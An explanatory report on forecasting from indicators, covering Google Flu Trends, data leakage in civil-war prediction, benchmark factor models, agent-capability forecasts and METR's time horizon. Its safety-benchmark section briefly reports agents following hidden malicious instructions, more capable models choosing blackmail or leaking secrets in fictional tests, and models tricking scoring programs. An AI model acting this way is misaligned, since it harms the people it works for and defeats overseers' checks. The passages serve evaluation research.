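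The 1,152 observations contain less information than 1,152 independent ones would, because they come from the same 128 weeks in nine regions and cover only four flu seasons. If they had been independent and all 50 million searches had been pure noise, the best search would have had a correlation below 0.2. The final model reached 0.90 on the data used to fit it, so that kind of luck can't explain the fit. But any search that rises every winter will match four winters of flu fairly well. The test data had the same weakness, since 42 weeks in nine regions amount to little more than one season. Correlation also ignores the level of the estimates, so estimates that were twice the true figure every week would still have a correlation of 1.

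### Two years of overestimates

The first version of Google Flu Trends missed the 2009 flu pandemic, which did not follow the usual seasonal pattern. Google revised the model that year, but the new version overshot the CDC's figures by more than 50% in the 2011–12 season, and at one point in 2012–13 its estimate was more than double the CDC's. It was too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from late August 2011 to the start of September 2013.

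A forecaster could have done better with the CDC's own older figures and the usual seasonal pattern:

| Estimate of current flu | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.486 |
| Older CDC figures and seasonal pattern | 0.311 |
| Both, plus Google's own recent errors | 0.232 |

The baseline's error was 36% smaller than Google's, and even three-week-old CDC figures estimated current flu better than Google did. The searches still contained useful information, because adding them to the baseline reduced its error by another quarter. Part of that gain came from correcting Google's estimates for their recent errors, which tended to persist from week to week.

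Changes to Google's search engine are a more likely cause of the two years of overestimates than media panic. Ginsberg and colleagues had warned that worried but healthy people might search for flu and inflate the estimates, but a panic could hardly explain more than one bad season. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun suggesting further searches to users, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, correlated closely with the model's errors. This correlation is suggestive, but the explanation is hard to confirm because Google never published the 45 searches the model used. Changes in how editors find incidents can distort incident databases in the same way.

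In *Twitter*, part of a published exchange about the case, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) say that such problems are not inherent to large datasets. A later flu model, described in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, supports this view. It starts from past flu levels and uses a lasso penalty to decide which searches to add. Its developers report that it was twice as accurate as a combination of Google Flu Trends and past flu levels, though they made these estimates in retrospect.

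### Significant causes that predict little

New civil wars are rare, and political scientists have proposed dozens of national characteristics that might cause them. In *The perils of policy by p-value*, Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010) argue that this research has produced many statistically significant results but little accurate guidance on where a war will begin. They expect that, unless researchers test their models on new data, the field will make little progress beyond the broad statement that income per person and population matter.

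*Prediction and cross validation* (Kindel, 2016) sums up the problem as overfitting. But a real effect can be highly statistically significant yet of little use for prediction. Suppose a dataset covers 6,000 country-years, each one country in one year. Wars start in 60 of the 2,000 poor country-years (3%) and 40 of the 4,000 others (1%). The difference is 5.7 standard errors, so it is almost certainly not due to chance. Yet issuing a warning for every poor country-year would catch only 60 of the 100 wars and raise 1,940 false alarms.

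Researchers often measure this kind of accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen case of war had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen case of peace, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In this example, predicting from poverty alone gives 0.64.

### How the machine-learning advantage disappeared

Older models of civil war use logistic regression, in which the log-odds of war are a weighted sum of the predictors. From 2016, several studies reported that machine learning did much better, using methods such as random forests, which average many decision trees fitted to random parts of the data. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, checked 12 studies that had separate test data and published their complete code and data. They found leakage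 in four, the same four that claimed machine learning was superior. All four appeared in leading journals.

In the study by Muchlinski and colleagues (2016), over 95% of the values in the test data were missing, including every value for 70 of the 90 variables. The team filled the gaps using software that they ran on the training and test data together, with the outcome included among the variables. The value it gave for a country's agricultural exports therefore depended on whether that country had gone to war. The filled-in values also clustered in narrow ranges. A random forest can use such a range to make predictions, but a logistic regression has one weight per variable, so it can only treat higher values as more or less dangerous.

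Kapoor and Narayanan's 2022 preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, demonstrates the effect with artificial data. Half of the 2,000 cases are wars, and the only predictor averages one standard deviation higher in wars than in peace. The best possible rule classifies 69% of the cases correctly. If 95% of the predictor's values were missing, accuracy should fall to about 51%, because most answers would be guesses. But when Kapoor and Narayanan filled the gaps the way Muchlinski and colleagues had, measured accuracy rose as more values went missing.

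Two published critiques of the Muchlinski study missed this leakage. In *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong*, Neunhoeffer and Sternberg (2019) found that the team had made a different error by using the same cross-validation both to choose the model's settings and to measure its accuracy. Suppose 20 settings all have a true accuracy of 70%, and each is measured independently with a standard error of 3 points. The highest of the 20 measurements will be about 76% on average. The other critique, Wang (2019), reused the filled-in data in a new comparison, as Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) had done earlier, so the leakage spread to both studies.

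Kaufman and colleagues (2019) used predictors that partly contained the answer, including other researchers' records of the same wars and an estimate of each war's length that was blank when no war had started.

The table compares the best machine-learning model in each study with the best logistic regression. The "with leakage" figures come from Kapoor and Narayanan's reruns of the original analyses. The Kaufman row gives the share of correct predictions, and the other rows give the AUC.

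| Study | Machine learning, with leakage | Logistic regression, with leakage | Machine learning, corrected | Logistic regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Wang | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman and colleagues | 0.990 | 0.987 | 0.974 | 0.972 |

The corrected Muchlinski result is weak evidence about which method is better, because the test data are still almost empty. The other three comparisons use much more complete data. For Wang's study, Kapoor and Narayanan also trained the models on earlier years and tested them on later ones, as a real forecaster would have to. Logistic regression then scored higher, 0.80 to 0.77.

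Kaufman and colleagues also chose a weak baseline, always predicting peace, which is right 86.1% of the time. Predicting the same as last year is right 97.5% of the time, which equals the best corrected model. This works so well because the task was to predict whether a war was going on, and wars often last for years. It would be of little use for predicting the start of a new war.

### Eight kinds of leakage

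Kapoor and Narayanan also collected reviews of errors from 17 fields, including medicine, computer security and satellite imaging, and counted 294 papers affected by leakage. They sort leakage into eight kinds. The last column gives examples for AI indicators.

| Kind of leakage | How it happens | Example with AI indicators |
|---|---|---|
| No test data | The analyst scores a model on the data used to fit it | Fitting a model to incidents from 2022 to 2025 and reporting how well it matches those years |
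| Joint preparation | The analyst fills gaps or rebalances the data before splitting off the test set | Filling in missing scores for early AI models with the help of later ones |
| Joint selection | The analyst chooses predictors using all the data | Picking the best of 65 harm series over the whole record and then running a backtest |
| Duplicates | The same case is in both the training and the test data | Counting one breach as five incidents, some in each set |
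| Illegitimate predictors | A predictor stands in for the outcome, as blood-pressure drugs do for high blood pressure | Predicting a quarter's incidents from news coverage of those incidents |
| Training on the future | Some training data are later than the test data | Fitting a model to 2025 and testing it on 2024 |
| Dependent cases | Training and test cases are related, for example because they come from the same patient | Putting two versions of one AI model on opposite sides of the split |
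| Unrepresentative test data | The test set leaves out cases that the claim covers | Dropping incidents that are hard to classify |

Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers answer 21 questions about these risks when they publish a model. They say the answers would have exposed all four civil war errors, which readers could not have found from the papers alone. But the answers can be wrong, and nobody can check them without the code and data.

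Google Flu Trends avoided most of these mistakes. Its developers tested it on 42 weeks of data that came after the training data and that they had not used to choose the searches. The test was still a poor guide to 2012, because no one can test a model on data from a future in which the search engine works differently. Removing leakage gives a fair measure of how well a model would have predicted the past, but a forecaster also needs to keep checking the model as new data arrive.

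### One hundred indicators and twelve quarters

With 12 quarterly observations, an indicator passes the usual 5% significance test if its correlation with the outcome is above 0.576 or below −0.576. Of 100 indicators that are pure noise, about five will pass. Each has only a 1% chance of a correlation above 0.708 or below −0.708, but if the 100 are independent, the chance that at least one will have a correlation that strong is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

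The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 100 indicators, each must pass at 0.05%, which raises the required correlation to about 0.85. This keeps the chance of any false pass to at most 5%. However, an indicator with a true correlation of 0.6, which would be very useful, would pass only about one time in twenty.

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a less strict correction in 1995, which limits the expected share of false indicators among those selected. For 100 indicators, the analyst ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than 5% × its rank/100. That indicator and all those with smaller *p*-values pass. If ten indicators have *p*-values below 0.5%, all ten pass, while Bonferroni would require each to be below 0.05%. With 12 observations, neither method can reliably find moderately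 useful indicators, so it is better to test five indicators chosen for good reasons than 100 chosen because they were available.

Chance matches are harder to recognise when indicators move together, as harm series from one database do. If one of ten such series matches the outcome by chance, the other nine probably will too, and an analyst could easily mistake the ten matches for ten separate pieces of evidence.

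### Testing a forecast before trusting it

A backtest is unreliable if the analyst used the test period to choose indicators, even with a correction for multiple comparisons. Suppose an analyst picks the best of 100 indicators using all 12 quarters of data and then backtests it on the last four. Even if every fit uses only earlier quarters, the indicator was chosen partly because it matched those four. The analyst should repeat the whole selection at each forecast date, using only the data available by then, as Pesaran and Smith did for UK inflation. If the chosen indicators change completely from one date to the next, they were probably noise.

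The data should also be of the right vintage, meaning the dataset as it stood on the forecast date. The vintage also affects the score. A forecast of 350 AI incidents for 2025 is 4 too high against the early total of 346, but 49 too low if later additions have brought the total to 399. Forecasters should therefore say, before they forecast, which vintage they will score against.

The same code should produce a baseline forecast from the same data vintages. For flu, the baseline was older official figures with a seasonal pattern, and for ongoing wars it was the previous year's outcome.

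Even in a careful backtest, the analyst's memory of what happened can still influence the model. The hackathon team, for example, changed its model's slope at 2021 because of a surge in incidents. Forecasters can avoid this by registering their forecasts, which means dating and publishing them before the outcome is known. A registered forecast of incidents should name the database, the period, the vintage, the baseline and the scoring rule. The weekly flu estimates sent to the CDC were close to registered forecasts, but they covered a single season, and the model's worst errors came more than three years later.

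### Too few outcomes to compare two forecasters

Registered forecasts accumulate slowly, so a forecaster may soon want to know whether a lead over the baseline is real. Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the standard test in 1995. For each period *t*, let *d*ₜ be the baseline's loss minus the model's, where the loss can be the absolute or the squared error. The test statistic is

DM = average of *d*ₜ / standard error of that average

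A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level if there are many outcomes.

The hackathon team's backtest of yearly incident totals covered three years. The baseline's absolute error minus the model's was −4 in 2022, −8 in 2023 and 44 in 2024, an average of 10.7 in the model's favour. The standard error is 16.7, so the test statistic is 0.64. If the differences are independent and normally distributed, two equally good forecasters would produce a statistic at least this far from zero about 59% of the time.

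Eight outcomes are still too few to show reliably which of two forecasters is better. Suppose one is better, and the average difference in loss is half the standard deviation of the differences. That forecaster would win about 69% of quarters, a substantial advantage, but a test adjusted for the small sample would detect it only about 23% of the time with eight quarters. An 80% chance of detecting it takes about 34 quarters, or eight and a half years. Without the adjustment, using the cutoff of 1.96 would give a false positive about 9% of the time instead of 5% when the forecasters are equally good. Counting wins doesn't help much, because winning seven quarters out of eight has a *p*-value of 0.07.

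Longer-range forecasts make this worse. Year-ahead forecasts issued every quarter overlap, so one surprise affects several errors in a row. The standard error has to account for the correlation between errors, and eight errors are too few to estimate it well.

Civil war researchers have the same difficulty when a test period contains few wars. Blair and Sambanis (2020) reported an AUC of 0.85 for their model, but the test data had only 11 new wars. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% range of 0.66 to 0.95 and found that the model was not significantly better than any of the four alternatives in the same study. A test with 11 wars could not have revealed a moderate difference between the five models, so this result doesn't show that they are equally good.

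Scoring many series at once adds less information than it appears to. For example, forecasts for 24 risk subdomains over eight quarters give 192 errors, but if the counts rise and fall together, those errors might carry little more information than eight independent ones.

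## Predicting test scores from a few capability factors

An incident database gives a forecaster a few counts a year, but a single new AI model can come with scores on dozens of benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. These scores form a table with one row for each model and one column for each benchmark. Most of the table is empty because nobody runs every model on every benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks. About four-fifths of its table's 6,802 cells were empty, even though it excluded models with three or fewer scores.

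The columns are also highly correlated. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) compared 4,395 models on 19 language and reasoning tasks and found an average rank correlation of 0.64 between tasks. The correlation was as low as 0.11 for some pairs, such as a task about sports and a logic puzzle about liars, and reached 0.93 for two tasks that involve recalling details from lists.

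If models that do well on one test do well on most others, a few numbers can summarize all of a model's scores. Forecasters treat these numbers as hidden (latent) factors, like those behind economic series. They can then estimate a model's missing score from its other scores, or predict results on a hard test from results on easier ones.

### Observational scaling laws

A scaling law describes how a model's performance improves with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Developers usually estimate one by training the same kind of model at three to five sizes, which is expensive and gives very few data points. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead uses 77 public models that other people had already trained, and their scores on eight benchmarks of skills such as general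 knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. The models come from 21 families, each a set of models built by the same recipe at different sizes.

They first reduced the eight scores to principal components, as economists do with hundreds of price and output series. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together explained about 97%. The first is roughly an average of all eight benchmarks, the second emphasises mathematics and programming, and the third mainly reflects programming.

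They then related the components to compute. Within a family, each component follows a straight line:

capability = θ × log(compute) + ν

Within a family, ten times the compute therefore adds the same amount of capability to a small model as to a large one. The values of θ and ν differ between families because some training recipes produce more capability from the same compute. The line explained over 90% of the variation in the main component within each family.

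In the last step, they predicted a model's score on a new test from its three components, *S*₁ to *S*₃, using an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

score = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)), where *z* = α + β₁*S*₁ + β₂*S*₂ + β₃*S*₃

When *z* is −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, the score is 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Steady progress in capability can look like a sudden breakthrough on one test because the score hardly moves at first and then climbs steeply.

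Ruan and colleagues checked the method by fitting it to 47 weaker models and predicting the scores of 30 stronger ones. They used only the weaker models to calculate the components and fill in the few missing scores, which avoids the leakage that spoiled the civil war studies. The new tests included four tasks on which earlier researchers had seen abilities appear abruptly, such as unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers. The components predicted these scores much more accurately than compute did.

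They also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They report that the curves predicted the newer models' performance accurately. Publishing the curves first makes this stronger evidence than a backtest, but the forecasts cover only four months.

The evidence is weaker for agents, which are AI systems that take actions over many steps. Ruan and colleagues held out the top 10% of models on two agent benchmarks, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one and only GPT-4 on the other. They describe the GPT-4 prediction as precise, but three held-out scores are too few to show how large the errors usually are. They also chose three components partly because that number worked best in most of their experiments, so the held-out scores may have influenced the method.

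The method predicts some of a model's scores from its other scores, so someone has to test the model first. Forecasting the scores of future models requires relating capability to time.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ruan and colleagues had a table with less than 1% of its scores missing. The Epoch Capabilities Index, maintained by the research group Epoch AI, is built for tables that are mostly empty. It uses the method of Ho and colleagues, which gives each model *m* one ability, *C*, and each benchmark *b* a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, α:

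score = 1/(1 + *e*^(−α_b(*C*_m − *D*_b)))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. If the slope is steep, scores climb from near 0% to near 100% over a small range of ability.

Suppose benchmark A has a difficulty of 0, benchmark B has a difficulty of 3, and both have a slope of 1. A model that scores 88% on A has an ability of 2, so it should score 27% on B. Another model scores 73% on B, which gives it an ability of 4. The two models' abilities can be compared even if they have taken no benchmark in common, but only if enough other models have taken both A and B to establish how much harder B is.

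Ho and colleagues fit all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimising the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on large values, as in ridge regression. Adding 1 to every ability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling every slope while halving every ability and difficulty. They therefore fix the common-sense test WinoGrande at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. That leaves 253 numbers to estimate from 1,324 scores, or about five scores for each number. On this scale, which uses different units from the published index, the original GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

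The method assumes that every benchmark follows the same S-curve, differing only in position and steepness. But guessing scores about 25% on a test with four options per question, and errors in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%. Difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because most models still score near zero on them. The assumed curve also determines the size of the gaps between models. A different curve might leave the ranking almost unchanged but make the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 look larger or smaller compared with earlier steps.

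The index also depends on which benchmarks are included. Splitting one benchmark into two halves would double its weight without adding any information. The collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning, so the index mostly tracks progress in those areas.

Ho and colleagues forecast abilities by extending the trend among the best models, which gained about 0.55 units a year (95% range 0.45 to 0.67). A forecast made this way in September 2024 would have been slightly too low for the following year, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. Ho and colleagues chose that date as a hard case.

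They also convert ability into METR's time horizon, which turns small errors in ability into large errors in the time horizon. In their formula, an extra 0.2 units of ability doubles the time horizon, and the ten best models in their data all lie within about 0.2 units of each other.

A single ability score for each model fits most benchmarks fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 results, it explains 81% of the variation on average, though this measures the fit to data the method had already used. The exceptions follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. On GeoBench, which requires understanding images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better.

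Greg Burnham of Epoch AI examined nearly the same data with principal components in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). He found that two components explain most of the variation, and that the main one roughly matches the index. Models score high on the other, which he named "Claudiness", if, for their general level, they are good at coding but poor at vision and mathematics. A forecaster interested in hacking or automated AI research would want both scores, because those activities depend heavily on code.

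### Six routes from the present to a future score

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to forecast frontier performance, meaning the best score by any model at a given date. They compared three ways of predicting a benchmark score from either a model's release date or its training compute.

The direct way fits a sigmoid from the starting variable to the score. The other two fit a straight line from the starting variable to an intermediate measure of general capability, then a sigmoid from that measure to the score. One measure is the first principal component of the models' other benchmark scores. The other is the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A model's rating rises when it wins a comparison, and rises more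 if its opponent is strong. Combining the two starting variables with these three ways gives six methods.

The indirect methods need more steps, but they can use more data. Forecasters can estimate how fast the frontier moves only from frontier models, and there are few of them. The relation between general capability and a benchmark score should be the same for weaker models, so Pimpale and colleagues fitted the sigmoid to data from every model.

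They ran a rolling backtest on 38 models and six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size and predicted the scores of each of the last three groups from the groups before it. The errors below are for frontier models, in percentage points, and are calculated as they were for UK inflation.

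| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The best method predicts the principal component from release date, then predicts test scores from the principal component. The second-best method uses Elo in place of the principal component. In a separate test on all the models, both intermediate measures predicted scores better than compute or release date did, with errors of 6.8 points for the principal component and 8.0 for Elo, compared with 10.2 for compute and 14.6 for release date.

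The ranking is uncertain because each test contains only a few frontier models, and some tests cover just two months. Using six benchmarks doesn't make up for this, since a model that is unusually good on one tends to be good on the others. Elo gives the second-best result when combined with release date and the worst when combined with compute, a difference that may also reflect the small number of models. Pimpale and colleagues did not include the simplest baseline, which assumes that the best score stays the same. That baseline would be hard to beat over two months.

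They chose the second-best route, through Elo, because almost all frontier models have a release date and an Elo rating. Developers no longer publish the training compute of most of these models, and many lack the benchmark scores needed to calculate the principal component. However, an Elo rating is meaningful only relative to the other models on the site, and it measures what users like. The rating and the principal component are far from identical, with one explaining 74% of the variation in the other.

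### The forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues applied the Elo method to three agent benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems, Cybench tests hacking skills, and RE-Bench tests AI research engineering. On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches human experts, and the highest achievable score is about 1.67.

An agent's score depends on its scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and organise its work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold that provided two command lines and a file editor and stopped after 50 messages. The best public scaffold for the same model reached 62%. The paper therefore makes two forecasts. The "low-elicitation" forecast uses 17 models run with the simple scaffold, and the "high-elicitation" forecast adds the best results from public leaderboards.

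| Benchmark | January 2026, low elicitation | January 2026, high elicitation | Date of reaching a high mark (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.0 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The dates for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench assume high elicitation. With the simple scaffold, the forecast date for 90% on SWE-bench Verified was almost two years later, in January 2028. The RE-Bench forecast is based on scores for only eight models, which helps explain why its range spans nearly eight years.

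The outcome on SWE-bench Verified fell between the two forecasts. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, six points below the high-elicitation forecast. That forecast was still useful, since assuming no change from 62% would have missed by 19 points. The low-elicitation forecast was much less accurate. In September 2025 Anthropic had reported 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a scaffold that offered only a command line and a file editor. That was 23 points above the score Pimpale and colleagues had predicted a simple scaffold would reach four months later.

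They had warned of this possibility. Most of their data came from models that improved through more training, and they said newer models that spend more computation on reasoning might progress faster. Anthropic's test let the model use a lot of computation for reasoning, so it doesn't exactly match their conditions. Specialisation probably contributed too, because Claude models do better on this benchmark than expected from their general ability. A forecast based on a single measure of general capability can't account for that.

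Flaws in the benchmark make the high-elicitation forecast difficult to judge. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. Those 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every problem but had those 82 solutions rejected would score about 84%, below the forecast of 87%. The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, so a model could pass a faulty test by remembering the accepted answer.

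Pimpale and colleagues assumed that scores could approach 100%. A sigmoid with a 100% ceiling will tend to overshoot as scores near a lower true ceiling, even if the forecast of general capability is exactly right. They could not have known about the faulty tests, but they could have allowed for an unknown ceiling by treating the curve's upper limit as uncertain.

The Cybench and RE-Bench forecasts are harder to check, because an agent's results depend on how many attempts and how much time it gets. For RE-Bench, Pimpale and colleagues used METR's scores without knowing the details of the scaffold, so a later result from a different scaffold would not show whether their forecast of 0.73 was right. A forecast of an agent's score needs to specify the scaffold, the number of attempts and the computing budget, just as a forecast of incidents needs to specify the database.

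### What the general factor measures

A factor that predicts many scores is not necessarily an ability. In psychology, a test has construct validity if it measures the trait it claims to measure. Kearns examined the construct validity of the general factor in AI benchmarks. In a standard factor analysis of his 19 tasks, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks share. Model size explained 47% of the differences between models on this factor. Kearns concludes that the factor is largely a stand-in for size.

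He proposes a model in which size influences several abilities, which in turn influence the scores. The model allows for measurement error, and he transforms the scores to allow for S-curves. The dominant factor then splits into three, which account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. They correspond roughly to simple counting and parsing, reasoning that involves common sense or sarcasm, and keeping track of many steps.

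However, Kearns also fitted a version that transforms the scores but leaves out size, and its three main factors account for almost the same shares, 41%, 37% and 14%. So the transformation seems to break up the dominant factor even without information about size. A straight-line analysis of S-shaped data can easily produce misleading factors, because easy tests stop distinguishing between strong models just as hard tests begin to.

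Kearns then hid one task at a time and predicted the scores of the top 20% of models on that task. The average squared error was 1.156 for his model, 1.473 for principal components and 3.561 for model size alone. His model's advantage over principal components is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.637), and 70% of it comes from a single task. The evidence is fairly good that several factors describe the scores better than one, but it doesn't yet show that they forecast better. Both methods clearly beat size alone, so the factors contain information that size doesn't.

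### Safety scores and general capability

General capability also affects tests that are supposed to measure safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) calculated a capability score for each of 26 chat models from the largest principal component of their results on 12 ordinary benchmarks. It correlated this score with the models' results on safety benchmarks. If the correlation is high, a developer could present a larger model as a safety advance, which the paper calls "safetywashing".

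They began with two tests that researchers use to measure alignment with human preferences. The correlation with capability was 0.79 for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena. Pimpale and colleagues used the same Chatbot Arena ratings to measure capability, so these ratings have served as an indicator of both safety and capability.

Ren and colleagues compare these figures with the average correlation between two capability benchmarks, 0.68, which makes the safety tests look too similar to capability tests. A component built from 12 benchmarks contains less noise than any single benchmark, so almost everything correlates more strongly with it. The component explains 70.8% of the variation in the 12 benchmarks, so a typical one correlates with it at about 0.84 (the square root of 0.708). MT-Bench's correlation is close to that, but Chatbot Arena's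 is clearly lower.

If scores on a safety test correlate highly with capability, the test can't show whether developers did anything for safety beyond making the model more capable. The safety problem may still be important. A negative correlation would be more worrying, since the problem would then grow as models improve.

Later work suggests that safety scores have much less in common than capability scores do. *Safety, or Just Capability?*, by Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), compares 18 models on three tests of agent safety. In R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are safe. InjecAgent tests whether an agent follows malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads, and AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. In the table, 1 is the safest possible score.

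| Model | Safe records recognised as safe (R-Judge) | Resistance to hidden instructions (InjecAgent) | Harmful tasks left undone (AgentHarm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama-3.1-8B has the best AgentHarm score of all 18 models and the worst R-Judge score. AgentHarm scores a failed attempt at a harmful task the same as a refusal, so this small model may look safe partly because it is not very capable.

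Even for one test, the link to capability depends on how researchers calculate the score. A model's general knowledge has a rank correlation of 0.71 with its overall accuracy on R-Judge, but only 0.16 with its ability to recognise safe records. R-Judge's headline score is also flawed because a program that always answered "unsafe" would get 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models that produced valid answers.

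Wang and colleagues also show how misleading a small sample of models can be. Across their first seven models, scores on R-Judge and AgentHarm had a correlation of −0.64, which would suggest that models better at recognising safe behaviour were more willing to cause harm. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. METR's suite typically covers fewer than seven frontier releases a year.

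*Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, published in 2026, reaches a similar conclusion with 134 models and eight safety benchmarks. One factor explains only 47% of the variation and fits poorly, while three explain 77%. One of the three measures how strict a model is about refusing. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones that look suspicious. Another factor, which covers truthfulness and a separate set of dangerous questions, is almost unrelated to strictness. Combining them into a single safety score would require choosing how to weight strictness against truthfulness, and that choice can't be made from the data alone.

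*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) finds the same contrast across 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks intended to measure the same capability usually rank models in a similar order, while those intended to measure the same aspect of safety often don't. A forecaster therefore can't estimate a missing safety score from other safety scores as confidently as they could for mathematics or coding. The safety benchmarks aren't necessarily badly made, since a concept such as harmlessness may cover several separate behaviours.

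### How a general factor hides a hazard

Suppose an analyst has 38 benchmarks, and one of them tests whether a model helps people make a dangerous virus. If each benchmark has the same variance, the virus test accounts for about 2.6% of the total, so factors could explain 97% of the variance and still omit it completely. If the virus test is uncorrelated with the other 37, and those are correlated with each other, the largest principal component gives it a weight of zero. A model could then go from refusing every virus request to answering all of them without any change in its score on that component.

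Averaging safety scores can also hide a hazard when the scores move in opposite directions. In Wang and colleagues' data, more capable models were better at judging whether an agent's behaviour was safe, but they chose blackmail or leaking secrets more often in fictional scenarios. The rank correlation between capability and avoiding those choices was −0.44 across 21 models. An average of the two scores could stay flat as models improve, even though the models' own choices, which matter more, get worse.

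A factor that explains little of the variation in scores can still matter a great deal for a particular risk. Ruan and colleagues' third component, which mainly reflects programming, explains little of the variation in ordinary scores, but the programming benchmark had a large weight in their predictions of how well models work as agents. An analyst who kept only the general factor would have discarded some of the information most relevant to autonomous hacking.

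The general factor is still useful as a baseline for each hazard test. An analyst can predict the new model's score on the virus test from its general ability, then check the residual, which is the difference between the actual and predicted scores. A large residual suggests that the model has an unusual skill or that its safeguards have failed, even if its overall score follows the trend.

As in any search through many indicators, some large gaps will occur by chance. If prediction errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 points, checking all 38 benchmarks would find nearly two gaps of more than 16 points for each new model. Checking five hazard tests chosen in advance would find about one for every four or five models. A 30-point jump on one of the five would stand out, but a 10-point jump would look like an ordinary error.

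## METR's time horizon

Scores on an index such as Epoch's have no natural unit, so it is hard to tell what a gain of 0.2 means in practice. METR's time horizon instead measures ability by how long tasks take people. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take people two hours. This doesn't mean that it can work alone for two hours, and models usually finish such tasks much faster than people do.

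### From tasks to a headline number

METR's 228 tasks fall into about 80 families of similar tasks. The shortest takes people about a second, and the longest takes between 20 and 30 hours. To find a task's length, METR pays professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For example, successes in one hour and four hours give a length of two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), rather than the ordinary average of two and a half. If nobody succeeded or nobody tried, a researcher estimates the length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that these professionals have about five years of experience but no prior knowledge of the project. A two-hour task therefore takes a new freelancer two hours, but someone who already knew the code might need much less.

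METR then gives the model a set of tools and runs it on every task, usually six to eight times. Each attempt is a pass or a fail, and reviewers look for attempts in which the model tricked the scoring program. In March 2026 METR published a detailed account of the statistics. The chance of success on a task of length *t* is

*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the S-curve from the benchmark indices, with the logarithm of task length as the difficulty. Each AI model has its own *h* and β, and METR fits them without using any other model's results.

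The best-fitting *h* and β are those that maximise the log-likelihood,

sum over tasks of *w* × [*S* log *p* + (1 − *S*) log(1 − *p*)]

Here *S* is the share of attempts that succeeded, and the weight *w* of a task is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four tasks that are each the only one in their family.

Solving the first formula for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate:

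horizon at *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

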